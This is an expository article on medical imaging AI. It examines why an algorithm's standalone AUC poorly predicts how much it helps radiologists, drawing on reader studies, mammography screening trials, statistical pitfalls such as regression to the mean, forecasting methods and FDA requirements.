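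Better calibration doesn't automatically help either, because users may not act on the numbers. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 12 of them. Participants saw the AI's answer either without a confidence level or with one, shown as a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. Their accuracy rose from 53% alone to 67% with the AI, well below the AI's 80%.

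When participants disagreed with the AI, neither kind of percentage detectably influenced whether they switched to its answer. Only participants who saw frequencies switched more often when the AI was more confident. For a calibrated confidence of 72%, they read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar lesions benign and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

Cao and colleagues attribute the effect to frequencies being easier to understand than percentages. But the second number is roughly the square of the confidence, so confidences of 60% and 95% become 36 and 90 out of 100, and the gap grows from 35 points to 54. Participants may have responded to the larger gap rather than the format. None of the displays made them significantly less likely to switch to the AI's wrong answers.

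## How readers, cases and clinical setting change both numbers

An algorithm's AUC depends on the patients it is tested on. How much it improves readers' performance also depends on the patients, as well as on who reads the images and under what conditions.

### Whether weaker readers gain more

Weaker readers make more errors for a good algorithm to correct. In the lung nodule experiment by Awai and colleagues, residents gained a lot and fully qualified radiologists did not. But weaker readers may also be worse at noticing when the algorithm is wrong, as some of the experiments with planted errors suggest.

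In 2024, members of Agarwal's team examined how AI assistance changed the errors of 140 radiologists from their chest X-ray experiment. They defined error as the average distance between a radiologist's probabilities and the expert panel's across 15 findings, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unaided errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. With the algorithm, some radiologists' errors fell by up to 1.4 points and others' rose by up to 1.3.

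The researchers could not predict which radiologists would gain. They tried years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. When they combined all three, the radiologists they expected to gain less improved by 0.09 points and those they expected to gain more improved by 0.07. A perfect forecast would have split the radiologists into a half that improved by 0.47 points and a half that got worse by 0.36.

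Unaided error was not a much better predictor. Radiologists with larger errors gained slightly more, but the association was not statistically significant across all findings. The radiologists who were best alone were mostly still the best with the algorithm.

The researchers got a different answer when they calculated unaided error and gain from the same cases, as an ordinary analysis would. Each extra point of error went with about 0.3 points of extra gain, and the result was highly significant. They attributed this to regression to the mean, which comes from the same kind of chance error that distorts comparisons across studies.

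Suppose every radiologist has a true accuracy of 80% with or without the algorithm, so that it helps nobody. Each reads 50 cases unaided. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points, so some score 74% and others 86%. In the assisted session, both groups average 80%, so the first group seems to have gained 6 points and the second to have lost 6.

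Real differences in skill weaken this effect but do not remove it. Let a reader's unaided score be T + e, where T is true skill and e is chance error, with variances σ_T² and σ_e². The assisted score is T + g + e′, where g is the true gain and e′ is a new chance error. The measured gain is then g + e′ − e. If g has nothing to do with skill, the covariance between measured gain and unaided score is −σ_e², because e appears in both with opposite signs. The slope of gain against unaided score is therefore

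−σ_e²/(σ_T² + σ_e²).

If true skill has a standard deviation of 5 points and chance error has a standard deviation of 5.7, the slope of gain against unaided score is −0.56. A reader who scores 10 points below average without AI will seem to gain 5.6 points more than the average reader, even if the algorithm helps everyone equally.

When researchers rank readers by their unaided scores and measure gain on the same cases, the same chance errors affect both the ranking and the gain. A finding that the lowest-ranked readers gained most may therefore partly reflect chance. Measuring skill on one set of cases and gain on another makes the errors independent. Comparing groups defined beforehand, such as residents and specialists, also avoids the problem.

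Martin took the same precaution with all 227 radiologists by measuring each radiologist's skill on every patient except the one used to measure the gain. This analysis counts right and wrong answers and also measures calibration, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and actual accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points.

| | Change in gain per standard deviation of unaided accuracy | p-value |
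|---|---|---|
| Calibration ignored | −0.34 percentage points | 0.052 |
| Calibration held fixed | −0.69 percentage points | 0.005 |

Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more. The average gain was 0.52 points. For radiologists with average calibration, the expected change was a gain of about 1.2 points at one standard deviation below average accuracy and a loss of about 0.2 points at one standard deviation above.

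The association between radiologists' accuracy and their gain from AI is weaker when calibration is ignored because accurate radiologists tended to be well calibrated, and well-calibrated radiologists gained more (0.49 points per standard deviation). The coefficients imply that a radiologist one standard deviation more accurate than average was about 0.7 standard deviations better calibrated. Ignoring calibration therefore shrinks the accuracy coefficient from −0.69 to roughly −0.34 (−0.69 + 0.7 × 0.49).

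The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In both, weaker radiologists gained slightly more on average, but the difference was not significant when the researchers considered only unaided performance. Martin found a significant effect when comparing radiologists with the same calibration, which the earlier analysis did not do. When Martin repeated this comparison on a list of 140 radiologists supplied with the earlier analysis, the estimate was −0.43 and not significant (p = 0.20), though a smaller sample makes a non-significant result more likely. The calibration finding is less certain because it was not significant with a finer measure that compares confidence and accuracy in ten separate bands.

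My reading of "weaker readers gain more" would therefore be too strong as a rule for choosing who gets the software.

A department that gave the software only to its weakest readers would probably do a little better than one that chose readers at random, but it could not tell which of them would benefit.

The algorithm's error on a case was a better predictor in the 2024 analysis. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their errors rose by 16.8. Errors also rose by 2.9 points when the algorithm overestimated by 20 to 40 points, but fell by 2.7 when it underestimated by the same amount. AUC does not capture this difference because it does not measure calibration.

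This finding fits the idea that more accurate algorithms help more, but it concerns individual predictions by one algorithm. Cases that the algorithm gets badly wrong may also be unusual in ways that affect radiologists. The pattern was unclear when the researchers measured gains in AUC. Nobody knows the algorithm's error on a new patient until the diagnosis is settled.

### Cancers that radiologists miss

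The choice of cases can greatly change an algorithm's AUC. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Watanabe, Lim and colleagues, 2019) reports that mammography software had an AUC of 0.90 on its developer's test set of 449 cancers and 836 normal examinations (a figure caption gives 0.875). The same software had an AUC of 0.66 on a set of 90 cancers that radiologists had missed and 32 normal examinations.

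To find the missed cancers, the researchers reviewed earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Two radiologists who knew each cancer's location selected the mammograms that should have led to a recall at the time. On average, these were taken two years before the mammograms on which the cancer was found.

Software with an AUC of only 0.66 helped seven radiologists find more of the missed cancers. They found 51% by themselves and 62% after seeing its marks, while their false-positive rate rose by less than one percentage point. Their sensitivity and specificity imply a mean AUC of about 0.64 without the marks and 0.69 with them. This gain of 0.05 is as large as that of the six chest radiograph readers whose algorithm had an AUC of 0.98.

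The radiologists always read the images on their own before seeing the marks, so a second look may explain part of the gain. The developer also paid for the study. But the radiologists missed much of the possible benefit, since each dismissed correct marks on about 17 cancers while adding about 10.

These cancers were hard for both the software and the radiologists, which explains both the low AUC and the useful gain. On easy cases the software would have had a higher AUC, but the radiologists would have needed it less.

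Even so, the seven radiologists found half of the "missed" cancers without help. This is regression to the mean again, now in the cases, because a cancer enters such a set when one radiologist overlooks it once, and another may well see it. The readers were also probably more alert because they knew the set mixed normal and recallable examinations, and because nearly three quarters of the examinations contained a cancer.

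An ordinary test set contains few missed cancers, so they hardly affect the overall AUC. Every pair that AUC counts contains one cancer and one healthy patient. If the healthy patients are the same throughout, the overall AUC is therefore the average of the AUCs for each type of cancer, weighted by how common the type is. Suppose that radiologists find 85% of cancers and miss 15%, and that an algorithm has an AUC of 0.93 on the first group and 0.66 on the second:

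0.85 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.66 = 0.89.

Two updates could then have much the same effect on AUC:

| | Cancers radiologists find | Cancers radiologists miss | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.890 |
| Update A | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.907 |
| Update B | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.905 |

Update A has the slightly higher AUC, but Update B could help these radiologists much more because Update A improves only on cancers they already find.

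A real product seems to have had an update like update A. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial algorithm that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update could still help a weaker reader, who would miss some of the cancers that these radiologists found, but it would help the radiologists themselves less.

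### From one screening programme to the next

AUC also varies between ordinary screening populations. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled standalone AUCs from 14 studies covering 1.2 million examinations. The average was 0.890 (95% confidence interval 0.858 to 0.915). The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's AUC would probably fall, was wider, from 0.731 to 0.960.

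The formula for the optimal combined AUC shows how much this range matters. A reader with an AUC of 0.80 whose scores correlate at 0.4 with the algorithm's could gain at most 0.015 in AUC if the algorithm's AUC were 0.731, but up to 0.161 if it were 0.960.

The 14 studies tested different products, so a hospital that has already chosen one probably faces a narrower range. But the review left most of the variation unexplained. AUC did not improve with publication year. It averaged 0.928 in European studies and 0.840 in studies outside Europe and North America, but the regions also differed in products and study designs.

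Enriched test sets and consecutive screening examinations gave nearly the same AUC (0.891 and 0.889). This makes sense if enrichment mostly adds cancers of the usual kinds. But changing which cancers are in the set can lower AUC from 0.90 to 0.66.

Radiologists' performance varies between studies as well. Three of the 14 studies give an AUC for radiologists alongside the algorithm's:

| Study | Algorithm | Radiologists | Difference |
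|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Ruiz (2019) | 0.840 | 0.814 | +0.026 |
| Marinovich (2023) | 0.830 | 0.930 | −0.100 |
| Kwon (2024) | 0.800 | 0.740 | +0.060 |

The algorithm with the lowest AUC had the largest lead over its radiologists.

Thresholds may not transfer either. The review describes a British programme in which the vendor's threshold would have meant recalling 48.3% of women. Adjusting it locally reduced the recall rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade to the mammography equipment then roughly tripled that rate.

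### Older computer-aided detection

Mammography clinics used detection software long before deep learning. It marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check, and US clinics eventually used it for more than 70% of screening examinations, according to Watanabe and colleagues.

In the laboratory study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women they recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

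Whether that is a good trade depends on how common cancer is. In the test set, where 26% of the women had cancer, the radiologists made about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer they found. In a screening programme with five cancers per 1,000 women, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would lead to half an extra cancer found and 69 extra false recalls per 1,000 women, or about 140 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found.

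Low prevalence also makes each mark less likely to be correct. The software placed 2.8 marks per case, so a radiologist who screened 1,000 women would see about 2,800 marks, more than 99% of them false alarms, and might naturally start ignoring them.

The older software helped little in clinical practice. A 2007 study of 43 US facilities found that cancer detection rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms after clinics introduced it. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. The AUC of radiologists' readings was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

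Watanabe and colleagues also summarize a larger 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues, which covered 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 women. Lehman's study found no benefit from the software. The odds ratio for sensitivity with the software was 0.53 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.97), which would lower a sensitivity of 85% to 75%.

Neither study randomized women or clinics, so other differences may have contributed. The old programs were also much weaker than current ones, so their failure is partly what one would expect from their standalone accuracy. Still, a program that improves sensitivity on an enriched test set can produce almost nothing but extra recalls in a clinic.

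### Current software in screening programmes

The strongest clinical evidence for newer software comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomized about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an algorithm scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also highlighted suspicious areas.

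Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI assistance and 5.0 without it. The false-positive rate was almost the same, and the number of readings fell by 44% with AI assistance.

After two years of follow-up, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

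Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. The rates correspond to 338 cancers found at screening and about 82 interval cancers with the software, and 262 and about 93 without it. Even with 93 interval cancers, finding 338 cancers at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers, whether or not they would have surfaced within two years. Some may have grown slowly enough to be left until the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm.

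MASAI compared one AI-assisted radiologist, or two for the women the algorithm rated as highest risk, with two unaided radiologists. The algorithm's choice of who got a second reading could be valuable even if its marks did not improve anyone's judgement. The trial is good evidence for that way of organizing screening, but unlike a reader study, it does not measure how much a radiologist working alone would gain from AI assistance.

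A US study of closely related software provides a more direct test. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that Emily Ambinder and colleagues compared 21,630 women screened before a clinic introduced the software with 24,520 screened afterwards. One radiologist read each examination. The detection rate rose from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 and the recall rate from 12.3% to 12.8%, but neither change was significant.

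The software correctly marked 156 of the 171 cancers diagnosed in the second period (91%), so it was not obviously at fault. But radiologists can find most of those cancers without help, and the figure leaves out cancers that nobody had yet discovered.

The study was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit. A rough 95% interval for the change in detection runs from 1.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women to 1.8 more, which includes the gain of 1.4 that MASAI found. This is another effect of low prevalence. A reader study with 100 cancers can detect a ten-point rise in sensitivity fairly easily, but in screening the same rise means about one more cancer found per 2,000 women.

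AI assistance may also have had less room to help in the US clinic, where radiologists already recalled about 12% of women, compared with 2% in MASAI's control group. With a recall rate that high, radiologists have probably already reported most of the doubtful findings that an algorithm could mark.

Other screening studies generally found more cancers with the software:

| Study | Comparison | Cancers per 1,000 without AI | Cancers per 1,000 with AI |
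|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomized, against double reading | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| AI-STREAM, Korea | Prospective, single reading | 5.01 | 5.70 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists chose when to use AI | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Ambinder and colleagues, US | Before and after, single reading | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The figures for AI-STREAM and PRAIM come from the 2026 meta-analysis. PRAIM covered 463,094 women, but its radiologists chose whether to use the software, so the radiologists who used it may have differed from those who did not. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) describes another retrospective study, of over 100,000 examinations, that also found more cancers without an increase in recalls.

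Differences between readers also appear in clinical practice. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. The general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000, while the specialists' did not change significantly. Regression to the mean does not explain this difference, because the groups were defined by specialty. But in the new workflow, a breast specialist also reviewed suspicious examinations that a radiologist had not recalled, so some of the general radiologists' apparent gain came from specialists. The lead author works for the software's developer.

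### What else the reader knows

In a clinic, other information can reduce how much an algorithm adds. Lee, Hong and Kim (2024), in *Diagnostic performance with and without artificial intelligence assistance in real-world screening mammography*, studied a Korean hospital where women had an ultrasound scan on the same day as their mammogram and radiologists had earlier images when these existed. The radiologists could see an algorithm's results only in even-numbered months.

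Their AUC was much higher in the months with the algorithm, although the difference was not significant. The algorithm kept running in the other months, unseen, which allows a useful check:

| | Months with AI | Months without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.844 | 0.710 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.851 | 0.723 |

In the months when radiologists could see the algorithm's output, its own AUC was higher by almost the same amount as theirs, probably because the cancers were easier to detect. In retrospect, 15 of the 17 cancers in those months were visible on the mammogram, compared with 8 of 12 in the other months. Relative to the algorithm, the radiologists did about equally well with and without its help. With only 29 cancers, though, the study could have missed a real gain.

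The radiologists also missed nine of the ten cancers on the mammogram that the algorithm missed. Ultrasound revealed those nine, which the algorithm's opinion on the same mammograms could not have done.

Earlier images may matter in a similar way. According to *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, algorithms had a pooled AUC of 0.87 on standard mammograms in reader studies, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. But algorithms performed about as well as radiologists' original decisions in consecutive screening cohorts. Enrichment does not seem to raise algorithms' AUC, so the gap probably closes because radiologists do better in the clinic, where they can check whether a suspicious spot was already there two years earlier.

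Part of the difference may be an artefact. In a screening cohort, the original radiologists decided which women had further tests, so a cancer that only the algorithm would have flagged counts as a false alarm unless it is diagnosed during follow-up. This makes the radiologists look better than they were.

Clinical radiologists also work faster and see fewer cancers than readers in a study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the report on PRAIM, says that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer. This could raise the gain from AI, because a tired radiologist overlooks more that the algorithm can catch. It could also lower the gain, because the radiologist has less time to examine the algorithm's marks and may dismiss them out of habit.

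A trial of chest X-rays suggests that AI assistance can help readers a lot under such conditions. RSNA's *AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection on Chest X-rays* (2023) describes how researchers randomly assigned 10,476 people at a Korean health screening centre to have their X-rays read with or without an algorithm. Radiologists detected nodules that needed follow-up in 0.59% of people when they used the algorithm and 0.25% when they did not. The rate of false referrals did not differ.

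These percentages correspond to about 31 and 13 people, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.6. Most nodules are not cancer, and the trial did not show that anyone lived longer. But the trial randomized patients in routine practice, and its outcome was a single radiologist's report, so it comes closer than MASAI to measuring reader gain in a clinic. Small nodules on chest X-rays are easy to overlook when almost everyone is healthy, which leaves more room for an algorithm to help than in the Korean hospital where every woman also had an ultrasound.

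## Measurements that forecast reader gain better than AUC

A hospital that wants to know whether an algorithm will help its radiologists can use several measurements that are more informative than AUC and cheaper than a full reader study. Each one narrows the range of gains the hospital can expect.

### A forecast in steps

In a fictional example, a hospital takes 1,000 old mammograms, 200 of them from women with cancer, and divides them among five radiologists. The radiologists work without AI, deciding whether to recall each woman and rating their suspicion from 0 to 100. The hospital then runs the algorithm on the same images.

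The radiologists have an AUC of 0.85 and the algorithm has 0.88, each give or take about 0.03. We can infer little from these two numbers about how much the algorithm would help the radiologists. The algorithm is clearly better than chance, and the gain cannot exceed 0.15 because the maximum AUC is 1.

The next step costs nothing extra. The hospital sets the algorithm to the threshold it would use in practice and counts who was right on each case:

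| | Both right | Only algorithm right | Only radiologist right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (200) | 130 | 29 | 17 | 24 |
| Healthy (800) | 525 | 115 | 115 | 45 |

If the algorithm's output changes a decision only when it and the radiologist disagree, this table limits how far assistance can raise or lower the radiologists' accuracy. The radiologists found 147 cancers alone. With the algorithm they could find up to 176, by accepting its advice on the 29 cancers that only the algorithm found and ignoring it on the 17 that only they found. If they did the opposite, they would find only 130. So their sensitivity with the algorithm must be between 65% and 88%, and by the same reasoning their specificity must be between 66% and 94%.

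Those ranges are wide, but a table like this can be enough to reject a product. If the algorithm had found only five of the cancers the radiologists missed, its advice could have raised their sensitivity by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The hospital can also use the ratings to calculate the correlation between the radiologists' suspicion and the algorithm's score. It should do this separately for each radiologist, because people use rating scales differently, and then average the results. If the average is 0.6 for cancers and 0.2 for healthy women, the algorithm tends to miss the same cancers as the radiologists, so it is better suited to clearing healthy women than to catching cancers the radiologists miss.

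With an average correlation of 0.4, the formula for the optimal combined AUC gives 0.908, so radiologists who used the scores perfectly would raise their AUC by 0.058. A hospital that needed a gain of 0.10 to justify the price could end its evaluation here. If the ratings don't fit the normal model, the hospital can fit a logistic regression to the radiologists' ratings and the classifier's scores on half of the images and measure its AUC on the other half.

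The hospital now knows how much its radiologists could gain from the algorithm, but it needs an assisted session to measure how they would actually use it. The session can be small because switching rates depend only on cases where radiologist and algorithm disagree. At least four weeks later, all five radiologists read about 140 of the mammograms: the 46 cancers on which radiologist and algorithm disagreed, 46 similar healthy cases, and about 50 cases on which they agreed. Each radiologist sees the algorithm's output for half of the images.

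The other half is necessary because a radiologist who rereads a missed cancer will sometimes find it without help. Here are the results for the cases of disagreement:

| Who was right at first | Correct with output | Correct without output | Cases in full set | Effect of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, only algorithm | 55% | 20% | 29 | +10 |
| Cancer, only radiologist | 60% | 85% | 17 | −4 |
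| Healthy, only algorithm | 50% | 25% | 115 | +29 |
| Healthy, only radiologist | 65% | 85% | 115 | −23 |

The forecast is that readers would find six more cancers and make six fewer false recalls. Sensitivity would rise from 73.5% to about 76.5% and specificity from 80% to 80.7%. Under the normal model, AUC would rise by about 0.02, a third of the gain from perfect use. If the hospital had shown the output for every image and compared the results with the original readings, it would have credited the algorithm with nine extra cancers instead of six.

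This forecast is still rough. Allowing for chance alone, the number of extra cancers could be anywhere from about one to eleven, and the true range is wider because the five radiologists read the same images. The algorithm also looks worse in the session than it is, because it is wrong on about a third of these images but only a fifth of the full set. Radiologists who notice how often it is wrong may follow it less than they would in the clinic. A session of this size can rule out a large gain or serious harm, but it cannot reliably distinguish a small gain from none.

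### The paired-error audit

In October 2026, Amoei and colleagues proposed that hospitals use the table of who is right as a formal test before adopting a tool. Their proposal was meant for language models, but the same audit would work for image classifiers.

Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, scores both sets of answers against a standard it chose beforehand, and sorts the cases into the four groups. It reports the results by type of case, with a stricter limit on shared errors where a mistake could do serious harm. It then repeats the audit with clinicians using the model, because comparing separate answers identifies only the errors the model could correct.

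In Amoei and colleagues' worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 15. The clinician's error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, they would share about seven (9.5% × 7.5% × 1,000). They share 15, which is 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if this ratio is above a limit such as 1.2, so this model would be rejected.

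That rule seems too harsh as a forecast of gain. The model in the example is right on 80 of the clinician's 95 errors (84%), compared with about 88 (93%) if their errors were independent. The ratio looks alarming mainly because errors are rare. In the mammogram example, radiologists and the algorithm share 24 missed cancers, 2.2 times the 11 expected if their errors were independent, but the algorithm probably still helps. The number of errors that only the model can correct and the number that only the model makes are better guides to the likely gain than the ratio.

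The audit also needs a great many cases. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at these error rates, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. In a 1,000-case audit, the hospital would expect to find about seven shared errors, but the confidence interval falls entirely below the limit only if it finds two or fewer.

The proposal is conceptual, and Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind comparing unaided clinicians with a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. Hospitals can run one only where they can establish the right answer, and they would have to repeat it after each significant model update. Overlap can also increase once the clinician and model work together. In an analysis of 58 cases that they cite, a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered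 second, but in 3% when it answered first. An image classifier doesn't see the radiologist's opinion, but a radiologist who sees the classifier's output first may come to share its errors.

### Forecasting from the algorithm's outputs

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, use people's decisions with one AI to forecast how well they would decide with another. Their method uses a function V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI's estimate, x, of the chance of a "yes". If V depends only on x, the forecast for a new AI is the average of V over the outputs it would give.

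The method needs many assisted decisions across the whole range of x, from either an experiment or existing records, and the new AI's calibrated outputs on representative cases. It does not need a theory of how people weigh advice, because V already includes the effects of their mistakes and any drop in their effort.

The researchers tested the method on fact-checking. In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, with probability estimates from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. The resulting V gave forecasts for a second experiment with 2,000 other people:

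| Arrangement | Forecast accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Every forecast was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result, and the method correctly predicted which arrangements would do better. It was much less accurate on the gain from assistance. The first two rows imply a gain of 6.2 points, but people gained only about 3.5. Small errors in opposite directions added up, which can easily happen when a gain is the difference between two forecasts. Measuring unaided accuracy instead of forecasting it would have lowered the predicted gain to 4.6 points.

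The forecast for people without AI was probably too low because the statements that the AI classified with high confidence were also somewhat easier for people. This violates the assumption that V depends only on x. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which the person and the AI always have the same information. If the AI outputs 50% because that information is no help, the person is right half the time. If it outputs 50% as a summary of cases that are all certain, half of them yes and half no, the person knows each answer and is always right, despite seeing the same x.

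In the fact-checking experiment, people's and the AI's assessments correlated at only 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones. In the mammography data, radiologists and algorithms correlated at 0.40 to 0.67 on cancers, so the method's error could be larger there. V is also specific to the group of people studied. The fact-checking participants gave the AI's evidence about three times the weight that the 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave to their algorithm.

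The method has an interesting implication for standalone testing. The researchers used the original V to forecast how people would do with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026:

| AI | AI alone | People who see its estimate (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% |

The AI's accuracy rises by 13.1 points and the forecast for assisted people by 8.9. The researchers needed only V and the new AI's outputs to make these forecasts. If the assumption held in radiology, a hospital that knew its radiologists' V could forecast their gain from a product's standalone test, provided it had the full distribution of calibrated outputs and not just the AUC. The researchers ran no experiment with people using Sol, so the last two forecasts are untested.

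### What the FDA requires

In the United States, companies usually bring radiology software to market through the 510(k) procedure, by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, called the predicate. The evidence they need depends on what the software does.

FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) sets the rule for software that marks possible abnormalities on mammograms, breast ultrasound, and X-rays of the lungs or teeth (21 CFR 892.2070). The company must present results showing that the product "improves reader performance". It may use standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable". An AUC alone does not show that readers improve, but a comparison with an approved predicate might help show it.

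Separate FDA guidance explains when a company may be able to skip the reader study. It covers related products, such as software that marks polyps or lung nodules on CT (21 CFR 892.2050). The company has to run the new software and the predicate on the same images and show one of three things:

- higher sensitivity without more false positives
- fewer false positives without lower sensitivity
- a better free-response ROC curve

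The new software must also mark much the same places as the predicate. The FDA notes that two products with similar sensitivity and false-positive rates may mark different structures, which could affect how clinicians perform with them. It expects this exemption to apply mostly to new versions of a company's own product. If a direct comparison is impossible, or the marks or intended use have changed substantially, companies should expect to run a reader study. The FDA recommends a standalone test in every submission.

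This is a sensible use of standalone accuracy. Requiring similar marks keeps the overlap between what the classifier and readers find roughly constant, so better accuracy should help readers more, as in the Seoul experiment. But an update that finds more of the cancers radiologists already find would also pass, even if it hardly helped them.

Software that scores how likely a lesion is to be cancer falls under 21 CFR 892.2060. The *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, from the consultancy Innolitics, lists both standalone tests and a reader study for these products. The score is meant to influence the diagnosis, so the FDA wants evidence that the score helps clinicians.

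Triage software (21 CFR 892.2080) is different because it changes when a radiologist reads an image, by moving urgent cases up the list. According to Innolitics, the main requirement is evidence that cases get faster attention without a loss of accuracy. Standalone sensitivity and specificity are well suited to evaluating triage, since an emergency that the software misses isn't moved up, however good the radiologist is. The FDA guidance on reader studies does not apply to triage tools.

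That guidance lists several things that affect how clinicians perform with the software it does cover, including when the marks appear, what they look like, how many there are, and whether users know what the software is designed to find, none of which AUC measures.

In October 2025, a consultancy acting for the software company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies with an earlier clearance skip 510(k) review for later products of certain types. Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that companies would instead have monitored these products after release. The rules on improving reader performance would have stayed, but the American College of Radiology noted that companies would have had more freedom to choose their testing methods.

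The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on April 1, 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency had put every submission for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold over several years, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the companies that made these submissions already had a similar product on the market. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice a faulty product, because a radiologist reading a mammogram often cannot tell a true mark from a false one without a biopsy.

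In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Its request could eventually change the tests for software that writes reports or suggests diagnoses.

Even a well-measured reader gain doesn't show that patients live longer or recover better. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a 2026 study of 1,357 AI devices across all of medicine, which found that only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. In a separate count, the researchers could link only three of the 1,059 radiology devices to a registered prospective trial. Their searches may have missed some trials, and a product without a trial may still have a good reader study.

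### The case for standalone testing

The best argument for AUC is that reader studies are expensive and can also mislead. A crossover study in which 15 radiologists each read 240 cases twice takes 7,200 readings. At $10 of radiologist time per reading, the figure used in the chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists, that costs $72,000, not counting the cost of collecting the cases and confirming the diagnoses. The fictional hospital's forecast took about 1,700 readings, or $17,000. Calculating an AUC on the same images requires no new readings.

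Reader studies also take time, mainly because of the washout between sessions. Innolitics advises companies to run the reader study first and collect more cases for standalone testing during the washout. That makes sense for a company in a hurry to submit, but a hospital that has not yet chosen a product should start with the cheap tests.

Anyone with the images and the software can repeat a standalone test and get the same AUC, but repeating a reader study with different radiologists may give a different gain. A standalone test can also include far more patients, so it can reveal problems that a reader study would be too small to detect. The Swiss comparison of mammography scanners used 22,673 examinations, and having 15 radiologists read each one twice would take about 680,000 readings.

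Even a precise result from a reader study may not show how much the software will help in the clinic. The FDA guidance warns that enrichment and unusually difficult cases can change how readers perform. Older mammography software helped readers in the laboratory but hardly at all in US clinics. Readers in a study may also be new to the software, and the result applies only to the version and display tested. After an update, the developer can recalculate the AUC within hours, while a new reader study would take months.

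AUC is also good for ruling out weak products. For the fictional hospital's radiologists, an algorithm with an AUC of 0.66 and the same average correlation of 0.4 would add nothing, even if they used it perfectly. Unless the hospital has reason to expect a much lower correlation, it can reject such a product without asking radiologists to read any images. The difference between AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88 is too small to choose between two products, so the table of who is right is worth the extra work.

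The case for AUC is strongest when no reader is involved. If a screening programme lets an algorithm clear some women by itself, nobody can catch the cancers it misses, so how well it ranks patients directly affects the result. Even then, the programme would use only one threshold, so the algorithm with the highest AUC may not be the best choice.
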